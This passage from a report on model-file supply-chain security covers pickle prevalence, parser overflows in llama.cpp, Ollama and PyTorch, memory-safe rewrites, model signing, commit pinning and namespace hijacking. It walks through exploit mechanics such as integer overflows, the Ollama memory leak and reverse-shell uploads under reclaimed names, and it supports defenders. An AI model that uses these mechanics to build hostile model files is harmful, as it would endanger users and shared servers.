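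Checking for symbolic links was not enough either. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) concerns hard links, which give an existing file a second name and look like ordinary files. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, a separate program for running these models, had a simpler version of the problem. Aikido, a security company, reports that versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0 accepted absolute paths and relative paths that lead outside the model's folder.

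These flaws let an attacker read files but not run commands. On a private laptop, the stolen text would stay in the victim's own memory unless the model's output or a saved copy later reached the attacker. The risk is greater for a company that runs customers' models and returns the results. A safetensors file avoids this problem because it contains no paths for the loader to follow.

### How far publishers have moved

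Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, but Qin and colleagues found it in only 9.3% of the repositories from July 2025 to June 2026 that they examined.

The different ways of recognising pickle explain only a little of the gap. Counting the 580 files that Qin and colleagues tested and excluded would have raised the 9.3% to only 15%, even if each had been the only suspect file in its repository.

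The age of the repositories explains much more of the difference. The 2025 count covered 16,661 repositories, many of them from before safetensors existed or before the main libraries saved in it by default. The 2026 count excluded these older repositories. It also included only models that had become popular within a year, many of them probably language models, for which safetensors and GGUF are now the usual formats. The 44.9% therefore describes what users could encounter on the whole hub, while the 9.3% reflects only what successful new publishers do.

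Adding the 10,023 newer repositories to the 2025 count would lower pickle's overall share to about 32%. This rough estimate assumes that every repository in the 2025 count stayed popular and unchanged. The real share could be higher or lower, because old models lose popularity and the estimate leaves out models created between March and July 2025. Still, the estimate suggests that new uploads alone would take years to make pickle rare.

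A repository can contain a pickle file that nobody loads. In the last month of the study by Kellas and colleagues, users downloaded repositories containing pickle files about 2.1 billion times, and 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also had safetensors files. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads the safetensors version when both are present, so many of these users probably never loaded the pickle, although they could still do so by calling `torch.load` on the old file.

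Old repositories usually keep both PyTorch and safetensors files because of how they were converted. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian et al., 2025) examined 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and that publishers were still updating in 2024. In these repositories, 418 updates added safetensors files, and in 95.7% of those updates the publisher had accepted a file made by Hugging Face's conversion tool. Of the repositories that used the tool, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files. PyTorch's own format was still the most common in the sample in 2024.

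The tool converts a model and sends its publisher a pull request, a proposed change that the publisher can accept or ignore. Across 35,094 repositories, 83.5% of these pull requests were still open and publishers had accepted 13.9%. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that publishers may distrust the format or the tool. Some may, but anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many pull requests must have gone to people who had not asked for one or had stopped maintaining the model.

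Some publishers had reasons for caution. In the 27 proposals that people had discussed at any length, they reported corrupted files, models that failed to load, and one conversion that seemed to produce the original model instead of the refined one. Tied weights, where two layers share one tensor, are a likely cause. Pickle's memo preserves this sharing, but safetensors does not allow overlapping tensors, so the converter has to keep one copy and rely on the model's code to restore the link. Mistakes in conversion seem more likely than damage by the format itself, a possibility the study raises, because safetensors stores the numbers unchanged. The study's forum posts cannot establish that the format is at fault.

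Changing the default appears to have worked better than asking publishers one by one. Most of the safetensors files that publishers added without the tool date from after November 2023, when Transformers began saving in the format by default.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), published on 8 April, announced that the format's trademark, code repository and governance had moved from the company to the Linux Foundation, which hosts the PyTorch Foundation. Hugging Face's two main maintainers still lead the daily work, and existing files and programs need no changes. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the foundation's technology chief for AI calls the format a de facto standard for distributing open models. The survey of new repositories gives that description some support, though he was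 speaking for the format's new owner.

The published plans include loading weights directly onto GPUs and supporting more kinds of compressed weights, but not adding the signature or version number that the auditors wanted. Hugging Face also says it is working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors in PyTorch's core to save models. Of the plans, this one could do most to reduce the number of new pickle files, because PyTorch's ordinary save function still produced them when Hugging Face made the announcement.

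## The view that parsers should be written in memory-safe languages

A data-only format contains no instructions for an attacker to misuse, but a program still has to read the data. Many programs, including llama.cpp, do this in C or C++, where a wrong number in a file can make the program overwrite its own memory. Supporters of memory-safe languages want developers to write parsers in a language such as Rust or Go, which by default stops the program before it makes such a write. The file formats would stay the same, so publishers and users would not have to change anything.

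### How one multiplication can corrupt memory

Suppose a file gives the number of entries in a table and then the entries themselves, each 8 bytes long. A careless C parser might read it like this:

```
uint64_t count = read_u64(file);
uint64_t *entries = malloc(count * 8);
for (uint64_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
    entries[i] = read_u64(file);
```

If the file declares three entries, `malloc`, C's function for reserving memory, reserves 24 bytes and the loop fills them. An attacker could write a file that declares 2⁶¹ + 1 entries. These would need 8 × (2⁶¹ + 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 8 bytes, but the largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the processor drops the 2⁶⁴ and keeps the 8. The program then reserves 8 bytes, enough for one entry, but the loop is still set to read 2⁶¹ + 1 entries. From the second entry on, it writes into memory that the program uses for something else.

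Programmers call the faulty multiplication an integer overflow and the faulty write a buffer overflow. If the loop ran to its end, the program would crash. But parsers usually stop when the file runs out of data, so an attacker can control how much memory the loop overwrites by choosing the file's length. Nearby memory may contain function pointers, the addresses of code that the program will call later. By changing one of these, the attacker can make the program jump to code they choose.

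### What Rust does with the same file

Rust's behaviour depends on how the programmer writes the multiplication and the write.

| Code | Result for 2⁶¹ + 1 entries of 8 bytes |
|---|---|
| C, as above | Reserves 8 bytes and writes past them |
| Rust, `count.checked_mul(8)` | Reports that the product does not fit, and the parser can reject the file |
| Rust, `count * 8` in a test build | Stops the program at the multiplication |
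| Rust, `count * 8` in a release build with default settings | Gives 8, then stops the program when it tries to write the second entry |
| Rust, writing through a raw pointer in an `unsafe` block | Can write past the 8 bytes, as in C |

Rust does not guarantee correct arithmetic, because plain multiplication may wrap in a release build, the optimised version that developers give to users. But Rust does check each ordinary index against the buffer's real length, which stops a wrapped number from causing an out-of-bounds write. The same check limited the harm from the overflow that auditors found in the early safetensors library.

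In Rust, an `unsafe` block permits a few operations that the compiler can't check, such as writing through a raw pointer or calling a C function. Ordinary indexing inside the block is still checked. For the extra operations, the programmer must ensure that every address and length is valid, as a C programmer must throughout a program. Rust programs need some unsafe code because they communicate with the operating system and with libraries written in other languages.

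Stopping the program can also cause problems. On a laptop, a hostile model fails to load, but an attacker could use the same file to shut down a shared server. Rust also doesn't prevent a parser from requesting too much memory. If a file declares 2⁴⁰ entries, the parser correctly calculates that they need about 8.8 terabytes and may try to reserve that much. To prevent this, the parser has to compare the declared count with the number of bytes left in the file.

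### GGUF's record since 2024

The first GGUF parser used most of the lengths and counts in a file without checking them. Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes six flaws that the data company Databricks found in GGML, the tensor library that llama.cpp uses.

| Value taken from the file | What the parser did with it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of metadata entries | Multiplied it by 48 bytes | The product wrapped, and the entries overran the block |
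| Length of a string | Added 1 | The largest possible length wrapped to 0, and the text overran the smallest available block |
| Number of tensors | Multiplied it by the size of one description | The product wrapped, and the descriptions overran the block |
| Number of elements in a list | Multiplied it by the size of one element | The product wrapped, and the elements overran the block |
| Number of strings in a list | Multiplied it by 16 bytes | The product wrapped, and the string records overran the block |
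| Type of a list's elements | Looked up the element size in a table | A type number beyond the table's end gave a meaningless size |

Databricks reported the flaws on 23 January 2024, and the developers merged fixes six days later. Cisco's security research group Talos had found the string-list flaw independently. In the test that Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* describes, AddressSanitizer caught the parser writing past the 192 bytes it had reserved, which were enough for 12 string records. This testing tool surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program as soon as it touches one.

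Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in llama.cpp* (2024) lists five flaws from the same period. At least one of them, involving the number of metadata entries, seems to be a flaw that Databricks reported under a different CVE number, so counting CVEs would overstate the number of separate flaws in the parser.

Similar mistakes came back after the 2024 fixes. In July 2025 the developers disclosed CVE-2025-53630, which OSV's *Integer Overflow in GGUF Parser can lead to Heap Out-of-Bounds Read/Write* (2025) traces to the function that opens GGUF files. Their fix missed some calculations in the same source file. According to the CVE Program's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in mem_size Calculation* (2026), an attacker could still make the parser reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of that memory. The developers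 fixed this second flaw, CVE-2026-27940, in build b8146.

Another flaw from March 2026, CVE-2026-33298, was in the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow* (2026) explains that certain dimensions made the function return about 4 megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The wrong size passed the parser's check, so the parser accepted the tensor.

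This history is a good argument for changing languages. A C++ programmer who fixes an overflow has to find every other place where the same values enter a calculation, and the 2025 fix shows how easily an experienced team can miss one. In safe Rust, a missed calculation could still give a wrong number, but the bounds check on ordinary indexing would stop the program before it wrote outside the buffer.

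Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), a message to a public security mailing list, alleges six more weaknesses in the GGUF parsers. Its author posted it on the day of the audit, so the list should be treated as unconfirmed. One claim is that the C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, while the project's Python reader has no such limit and might try to read about 32 gigabytes of dimensions. If the claim is right, the missing limit could exhaust the machine's memory, but it would not by itself let the file overwrite other objects.

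ExecuTorch, Meta's program for running PyTorch models on phones and other small devices, also had a group of memory flaws that became public in August 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54952* (2025) describes an overflow that could make it reserve memory regions that were too small, and NVD's *CVE-2025-30405* describes another that could make it place objects outside their memory. GCVE's *CVE-2025-30404* (2025) describes a third that could make two allocations overlap, so that writing to one object changed another. These flaws matter most if an app accepts models from strangers. An app that comes with its own model is harder to attack because the attacker would first have to replace the file.

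### A rewrite that removed an unreported flaw

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on a user's own machine, is mainly written in Go but uses C and C++ for heavy computation. In May 2025 its developers rewrote the code for one family of image-and-text models, mllama, in Go, without knowing that the old C++ code contained a serious flaw. Researchers at the code-analysis company Sonar reported the flaw on 15 May, two days after version 0.7.0 had removed it, according to Gerste's *Ollama Remote Code Execution*.

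An mllama file includes a list of layer numbers to mark as "intermediate". The old code created a collection with one true-or-false value per layer and used the listed numbers as positions in it, without checking that they were below the number of layers. C++ packs such values into single bits, so an attacker could change a chosen bit past the end of the collection from 0 to 1. A bounds check on the index, which Go performs by default, would have stopped this. Checked arithmetic would not have helped, because no multiplication was involved.

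Sonar's researchers turned this flaw into code execution by changing empty function pointers that the program used during inference. Their method worked on a copy of Ollama they had built themselves, which always loaded its code at the same addresses. It failed on official releases, which load the code at a random address. The researchers believe an attacker could get around this but did not try. Gerste calls such protections "just a band-aid". That slightly understates their value, since this one stopped the researchers' attack, but it left the flaw in place for someone with more time.

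### How a Go program leaked its memory

A later flaw in Ollama shows the limits of using a memory-safe language. It was in the code for quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. That code multiplies a tensor's declared dimensions to calculate how many numbers to convert, but before version 0.17.1 it did not check that the file contained that many. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) demonstrates the flaw with a GGUF file that declares a million numbers but contains only a fraction of them.

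Normally, a Go program stops if it tries to read past the end of a buffer. But Ollama's conversion code used Go's `unsafe` package to pass a memory address to a C function, along with the declared number of elements. The C function read that many numbers, continuing into whatever lay after the tensor in memory. Ollama then saved the result as a new model. On a shared server, this model could contain other users' conversations, passwords and access keys. An attacker could retrieve them by telling Ollama to upload the model to the attacker's own server.

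The attack mainly threatens servers that let strangers submit models. Someone who runs a hostile GGUF file on a private laptop would not send the leaked memory anywhere unless they also converted and uploaded the model. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, counts roughly 300,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet and says that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. GCVE's *Ollama heap out-of-bounds read in GGUF tensor parsing leaks server process memory* (2026) instead says that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the same machine, and that the exposed servers use a different, documented setting. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports the same local-only default for the Windows desktop version, so GCVE's account seems more likely, at least for ordinary installations.

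The fix made Ollama confirm that each tensor lies within the file and check the length again just before the unsafe read. A C++ program could have made the same checks. Go's advantage was that it narrowed the search for memory bugs, because a reviewer can start with the places that use `unsafe`. Cyera calls the conversion code the only such place in Ollama, although Gerste quotes another from an earlier version, where Go code passes text to C++.

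Communication about the fix was poor. Ollama's developers shared a proposed fix with Cyera on 25 February 2026. On 22 April, the CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) described what appears to be the same flaw under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. The center's staff had not managed to reach the developers and told readers that no patch was available. Someone who relied on that notice might sensibly have disabled model uploads but would not have known to upgrade.

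### CVE-2026-24747: corrupting memory through a restricted loader

PyTorch's `weights_only` loader is Python code, but it still had a memory bug because the tensors it builds are C++ objects. Ji'an Zhou found the flaw, CVE-2026-24747, and PyTorch's developers disclosed it on 27 January 2026. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code without naming any forbidden function, so the allowlist did not block it.

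OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes. First, when the loader handled the pickle opcodes SETITEM, which stores one value, and SETITEMS, which stores several, it did not check that the object receiving the values was a dictionary. Second, a PyTorch archive declares how many numbers each block of tensor data contains, and the loader did not properly check this against the actual data.

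The advisory does not explain how an attacker would use these gaps, but Python's rules suggest one way. In Python, `x[key] = value` stores an entry if `x` is a dictionary and changes numbers in place if `x` is a tensor. A file might therefore have been able to use SETITEM to write into a tensor's memory. If the tensor's declared size also exceeded its data, the write could have landed outside that memory. Python would not have caught this, because PyTorch's compiled code performs the write.

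The flaw affects PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, which fixes it. Many people get PyTorch through another distributor and have to wait for that distributor to release the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in the bookworm (1.13.1) and trixie (2.6.0) releases as vulnerable. Red Hat had issued a fix for its OpenShift AI product by 15 July, when it last updated its entry in the public record.

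The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, but sources disagree about whether working attacks exist. In the CVE Program's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed exploitation as "none" on 30 January. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024* calls the flaw "fully weaponized" without giving a source. CISA's entry dates from three days after the disclosure, so it can't rule out a later attack, but Positive Technologies' unsupported claim is not good evidence of one.

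CISA also recorded no exploitation of the Ollama leak when it assessed the flaw in May, and for CVE-2026-27940 in llama.cpp it recorded only a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible. But researchers have found many malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. For now, a user who downloads models from strangers has more reason to worry about pickle than about a memory bug in a GGUF parser. That could change as pickle becomes less common and attackers look for other methods. Memory bugs may also be getting easier to find, as Jeremy Brown, who reported the Ollama flaw to the CERT Coordination Center, found it with the help of AI.

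### Evidence from other software

The strongest evidence for memory-safe languages comes from outside machine learning. In June 2025, CISA and the US National Security Agency published joint guidance on adopting them. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for memory bugs. Measurements from a large project support the agencies' recommendation and are stronger evidence than the endorsement itself.

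Google has such measurements for Android. The operating system had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that such bugs made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. Because the absolute number had already fallen, an increase in other kinds of bugs is unlikely to explain the lower share.

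Vander Stoep also reports that Android's Rust code has about a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities for its size than its C and C++ code. Google's developers chose which parts to write in Rust, and researchers have had many more years to find bugs in the older C and C++ code. These differences could account for some of the gap, though probably not a factor of a thousand. According to a forum summary of *Rust in Android*, the Rust code also had one near miss, CVE-2025-48530, which Google caught before release.

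Google's developers also withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spend 25% less time reviewing them. This weakens the objection that a safer language slows development. But these figures apply to a team that already knows Rust, and they are little help in estimating the effort of learning the language or translating a working C++ program.

Browsers are a closer comparison to model loaders because they constantly parse files from strangers. Mozilla added a Rust parser for MP4 video to Firefox in 2016, and Google has replaced FreeType, a C library, with Rust code for web fonts in Chrome. These formats are at least as complicated as GGUF, so a Rust parser for model files is feasible. Safetensors, a much simpler format than GGUF, already has one.

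### Cheaper ways to protect a C++ parser

Opponents of a rewrite mostly accept that memory-safe languages prevent memory bugs, but argue that other measures prevent enough of them with less effort. According to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, even the agencies behind the 2025 guidance accept that other languages "remain practical necessities" in some places. Their examples include existing code and third-party libraries, which make up much of machine learning software.

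One alternative is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds a parser a huge number of altered files and checks for crashes. Developers often run it with AddressSanitizer, which stops the program on a small overflow even if the overflow would otherwise have caused no visible harm. Fuzzing doesn't require rewriting the parser in another language, and it can run every night on a spare machine. It is well suited to finding mistakes like those in the first GGUF parser because fuzzers try extreme values.

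Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that none remain. It is also less effective when a file has to satisfy many conditions before the parser reaches the faulty code. Sonar's researchers spent considerable time building a small model whose metadata and tensors matched well enough for Ollama to load it. A fuzzer that alters bytes at random would break that match in most attempts, unless its developers programmed it to follow the format.

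C and C++ programmers can also add the missing checks by hand. In the C example, rejecting any file in which `count` is larger than the number of remaining bytes divided by 8 would prevent both the overflow and the request for 8.8 terabytes, which Rust would allow. In C++, `.at()` checks bounds when reading or writing list elements, and it would have stopped the mllama flaw. Common compilers also offer a multiplication that reports overflow. These tools can do much of what Rust does if programmers remember to use them everywhere, whereas Rust checks bounds unless someone writes `unsafe` to avoid it.

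A sandbox is another alternative, which Chromium's developers treat as a partial substitute for a memory-safe language. Their "Rule of 2" lets code have at most two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, being written in an unsafe language, and running with high privileges. Under this rule, a C++ parser for downloaded models would need a tight sandbox, but a Rust parser would not. Many users load models in an ordinary C++ program under their own account, which comes close to having all three properties.

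Performance is a weak objection to rewriting a parser, because checking a few thousand lengths takes almost no time compared with reading gigabytes of weights. It is a more serious objection to rewriting the inference code, which may perform billions of operations for each word a model produces. Developers have spent years tuning that code in C++ and CUDA, and nobody is likely to rewrite all of it soon. Ollama's developers replaced the mllama file-handling code with Go but still run inference in C and C++.

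A parser in a safe language therefore has to pass its results to unsafe code through bindings, the functions that connect the two languages. If the parser passes on a tensor's declared dimensions without checking them against the data, the C++ code can still read or write out of bounds, as it did in Ollama's converter. A well-designed parser would check every size first and pass on only tensors whose dimensions match their data. Developers would then have to rewrite only the file reader, which is a small part of the code in most projects, and review the bindings especially carefully.

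### Why pickle is dangerous in a memory-safe language

Python is memory-safe. SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* lists it alongside Rust, Go and Java. Pickle is Python's own serialization format, but a pickle that calls `os.system` reads and writes only memory that Python has properly reserved, so no bounds check fails.

Rewriting the pickle loader in Rust would not by itself stop a hostile file from running code. If the new loader still imported any callable the file named and called it on reaching REDUCE, it would still run the attacker's command. An allowlist could block those callables, but a Python loader can apply one equally well. A memory-safe language therefore addresses only one of the two ways a hostile file can take over a machine, which is by exploiting memory errors in the parser.

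Memory-safe languages also don't stop a loader from opening the wrong file. A Rust program that followed the external-data paths in a hostile ONNX file would still read the user's private documents. For loading old pickle files from strangers, a restricted loader or a sandbox helps more than a new parser. In safetensors and GGUF files, the weights contain no executable code, so memory bugs are a larger part of the remaining risk and the choice of language matters more.

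## The view that users should verify who published a file

Checks on a file's contents sometimes miss attacks. Scanners have passed disguised payloads, and even PyTorch's restricted loader had a memory bug. Supporters of verification conclude that users should at least confirm they have the same file a known publisher released.

A hub stores a model before it reaches the user, and a company may also copy it to its own servers. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide written by staff of Google, Nvidia, IBM and other companies, recommends that publishers sign their models so that users can detect changes made anywhere along the way. The guide claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only for users who check the signature.

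### How a publisher signs a model

Signing relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. To create a digital signature, the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to apply these tools to models. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Its signing tool works as follows:

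1. It hashes every file in the model's folder. It can also hash a very large file in pieces, which is faster.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, such as `model.sig`, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

Before loading the model, the user runs the tool again to check the signature, hash the downloaded files and compare the hashes with the manifest. The method works for any format because the tool never interprets the files.

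Suppose a model has three files, and someone with access to the hub changes the number of layers in the configuration from 12 to 11. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `7c1e` | `b902` |
| `model.safetensors` | `41af` | `41af` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `e83d` | `e83d` |

Verification fails because one hash differs, even though the weights are intact. If the attacker also changes `7c1e` to `b902` in the manifest, the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, but verification would still fail because the user is checking for the publisher's key.

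The attacker's remaining option is to delete `model.sig`. Kliukovkin (2026) therefore argues in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a missing signature must block a model just as a wrong one does. He has proposed such a check for KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of machines. He also found that, for a 140 GB model, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

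The example also depends on the manifest covering every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when a publisher signs only some files, such as the weights, because the attacker can change the unsigned templates. Signing the whole release would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

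With a long-lived key, the publisher creates one pair of keys and uses it for every release. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the OpenSSF tool, gives commands of this form:

```
model_signing sign key my-model --private_key key.priv \
    --signature model.sig
model_signing verify key my-model --signature model.sig \
    --public_key key.pub
```

Signing a model file with a long-lived private key works without an internet connection, but the publisher has to protect the key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malware in the publisher's name. The user also needs a trustworthy copy of the public key. If the only copy is on the model's download page, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the key and the model.

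Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to keep a key. The publisher logs in with an account at a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a fresh key to that account and soon expires. The tool signs the manifest and records the event in a public log whose entries nobody can change or remove unnoticed. To verify the model, the user names the account and the provider:

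```
model_signing verify my-model --signature model.sig \
    --identity "releases@example.org" \
    --identity_provider "https://accounts.google.com"
```

The tool checks that the certificate belongs to the account the user specifies and that the log contains the signature, and then compares the files. There is no default account, so the user must find out from a reliable source which one the publisher uses.

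An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can still sign models with it. Sigstore's log doesn't prevent this, but publishers who monitor the log can spot signatures they did not make. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because the log prevents split-view attacks, in which an attacker shows different users different versions.

### Pinning a download to a commit

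A user can get some of this protection even if the publisher signs nothing. A model repository on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which records each version as a commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash calculated from the files and the earlier history, so changing a file produces a different hash. A branch name such as `main` is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever the publisher uploads something.

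Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads the latest version unless the user specifies a revision:

```
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "Author/ModelName",
    revision="3f786850e387550fdab836ed7e6dc881de23001b")
```

A user who specifies a full commit hash gets the same files next month as today, even if someone takes over the publisher's account in between. Writing `revision="main"` doesn't protect the user this way, because whoever controls the repository can change which commit `main` points to, even between a security check and the download that follows. Hugging Face's Diffusers library had a race condition of this kind.

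A commit hash doesn't identify the publisher, and a user who pins a malicious version will keep getting it. Pinning also relies on the hub to send the right files unless the user's software recalculates the hashes. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that users record a hash of the model's manifest and have KServe compare it with the files that arrive. That would also detect changes made by someone who controls the storage.

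### Account names that change hands

Requesting a model by name alone is risky because someone else can take over the name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. A stranger who did so could upload a model at the old address, and any program that still requested that address would download it.

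If a publisher deletes its account, requests for its models fail, which gives users a chance to notice. The change is harder to notice if the models have been transferred to another account first. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old addresses, so existing programs keep working and nobody updates them. Once a stranger registers the old account name and uploads models with the same names, the redirection stops, and those programs download the stranger's models instead.

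Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In each catalogue they found models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it through the service. Both attempts gave them access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access. On Azure they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them an initial foothold in the customer's cloud environment. They removed the payloads afterwards.

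The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names a stranger could claim. They informed Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. This does not protect programs that download models directly from Hugging Face.

Pinning a commit would stop the attack, because the stranger's repository would not contain that commit unless the stranger uploaded the original files. Checking a signature would also stop it, because registering a deleted Hugging Face name doesn't give the stranger the old publisher's signing key or login. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning and, for sensitive systems, keeping a scanned copy of the model in storage the organisation controls.

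### Who signs models in 2026

Nvidia has gone furthest in signing its models. The company states in its contribution to the Coalition for Secure AI's guide that every Nvidia model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has had an OMS signature. Nvidia could introduce this quickly because it was signing its own models in its own catalogue. A hub that accepts uploads from anyone needs far more publishers to cooperate.

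Google helped to develop the signing tool and announced version 1.0 in April 2025 as a stable release. Google also said it planned to build signing into the process of uploading models to hubs. That October, however, the tool's own listing still classed version 1.1.1 as alpha software. IBM signs its Granite language models with Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

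Hugging Face displays a tag next to commits that a publisher has signed with GPG, an older tool that uses long-lived keys. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. The figure predates the OMS specification, so the share may have risen since.

Signatures also only help if someone checks them. Many companies use Kubernetes to run software on clusters, and Sigstore offers an add-on for it that verifies a model before the program that uses it starts. But the add-on covers only programs an administrator has marked for checking, and in July 2026 Kliukovkin still described verification at this stage as manual.

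### When a valid signature is not enough

A signature identifies who approved a file, but a publisher can approve a harmful file. Someone who uploads a malicious pickle can sign it through Sigstore with an ordinary email account, and verification will succeed for anyone who accepts that account. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells users to decide first which publishers they trust. It adds that an organisation may still want to refuse files in certain formats, such as pickle, whoever signed them.

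A trusted publisher can also sign malware without knowing it. In the SolarWinds attack, disclosed in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's software during the build, and the company then signed the result. To reduce this risk, the coalition advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again when they publish it. If an insider alters the model in between, the two manifests will differ. This doesn't help if the attacker was already inside the training system.

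An attacker who controls the storage can also replace a model with an older one that the same publisher signed. The older model's signature is still valid, even if the publisher withdrew that version because of a serious flaw. Kliukovkin would have users specify the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version, but he leaves open how to ensure that a version is recent. Users who have pinned a commit don't have this problem if their software checks the hashes.

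The more practical objection is that a user who insists on signatures would have to give up most of what a hub offers, because so few small publishers sign. Verification suits organisations that use models from a short list of publishers, and such a list can cover many popular models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular GGUF repositories, which came from only 61 publishers.

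### Quantised copies

Many of those publishers distribute other people's models, which they have quantised so that the weights fit on an ordinary computer. Quantising changes the file's bytes, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest quantiser can also sign an altered copy. As Liu and Tsai point out, the new signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the signed original.

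In principle, a user could repeat the quantisation and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai found that none of the 198 repositories recorded enough information to do this. All of them lacked a full record of the software build that did the quantising, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings. The original weights and any calibration data (measurements of how much each weight matters) were available, at least in principle, for 148 of the repositories.

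Build settings matter because some builds multiply and add in a single step and round once, while others round after each operation. The tiny difference can change the scale the quantiser chooses for a block of weights, and so the bytes it stores. Two honest people who quantise the same model can therefore produce files with different hashes.

The researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. After adding the arithmetic setting and the exact number format of each tensor, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 computer. The result of zero out of 198 is therefore due more to poor records than to any obstacle in quantisation itself. In a further test, turning off the combined multiply-and-add step gave identical files on both kinds of processor they tried, with no clear loss of quality.

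Liu and Tsai propose that quantisers sign a manifest of everything used to make the quantised copy, so that others can reproduce it. Until that becomes common, a user whose machine can hold the full-size model can download the signed original, verify it and quantise it locally.

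## Does a safe weights file make the whole repository safe?

Few small publishers sign their models, so someone who downloads a stranger's model usually has to judge it by its contents. The weights are increasingly stored in a data-only format such as safetensors. But a loader also reads the repository's configuration and may run its Python files, and defenders disagree about how much danger these still pose.

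One side argues that data-only weights almost eliminate the problem. For a common architecture, the loader takes only a name and some dimensions from the configuration and finds the matching code in a library the user has already installed. Python files in the repository run only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, security teams that assess Hugging Face models consider loading safe as long as nobody turns the setting on.

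Critics reply that the route to code execution has moved from the weights into the configuration. Digregorio and colleagues argue that a file format alone cannot guarantee safety, because safety depends on what the loader does with the contents. Unit 42 accepts that the newer formats may be secure on their own, but warns that the code that reads them has a very large attack surface.

The dispute turns on what a configuration can make the loader do. Both of these invented fragments are valid JSON:

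```
{"architecture": "llama", "layers": 12}

{"module": "builtins", "function": "len", "arguments": ["abc"]}
```

A loader can handle the `llama` fragment by looking up the name in a fixed table of architectures, but it can handle the `len` fragment only by importing and calling a function named in the file, as pickle does.

### Keras and its safe mode

Keras has the longest public record of problems with configurations that name Python objects. A .keras file contains a `config.json` that describes the model as nested entries, which Keras recursively turns into Python objects. An entry can name the module and class or function it needs, so Keras can restore many models without further code from the publisher.

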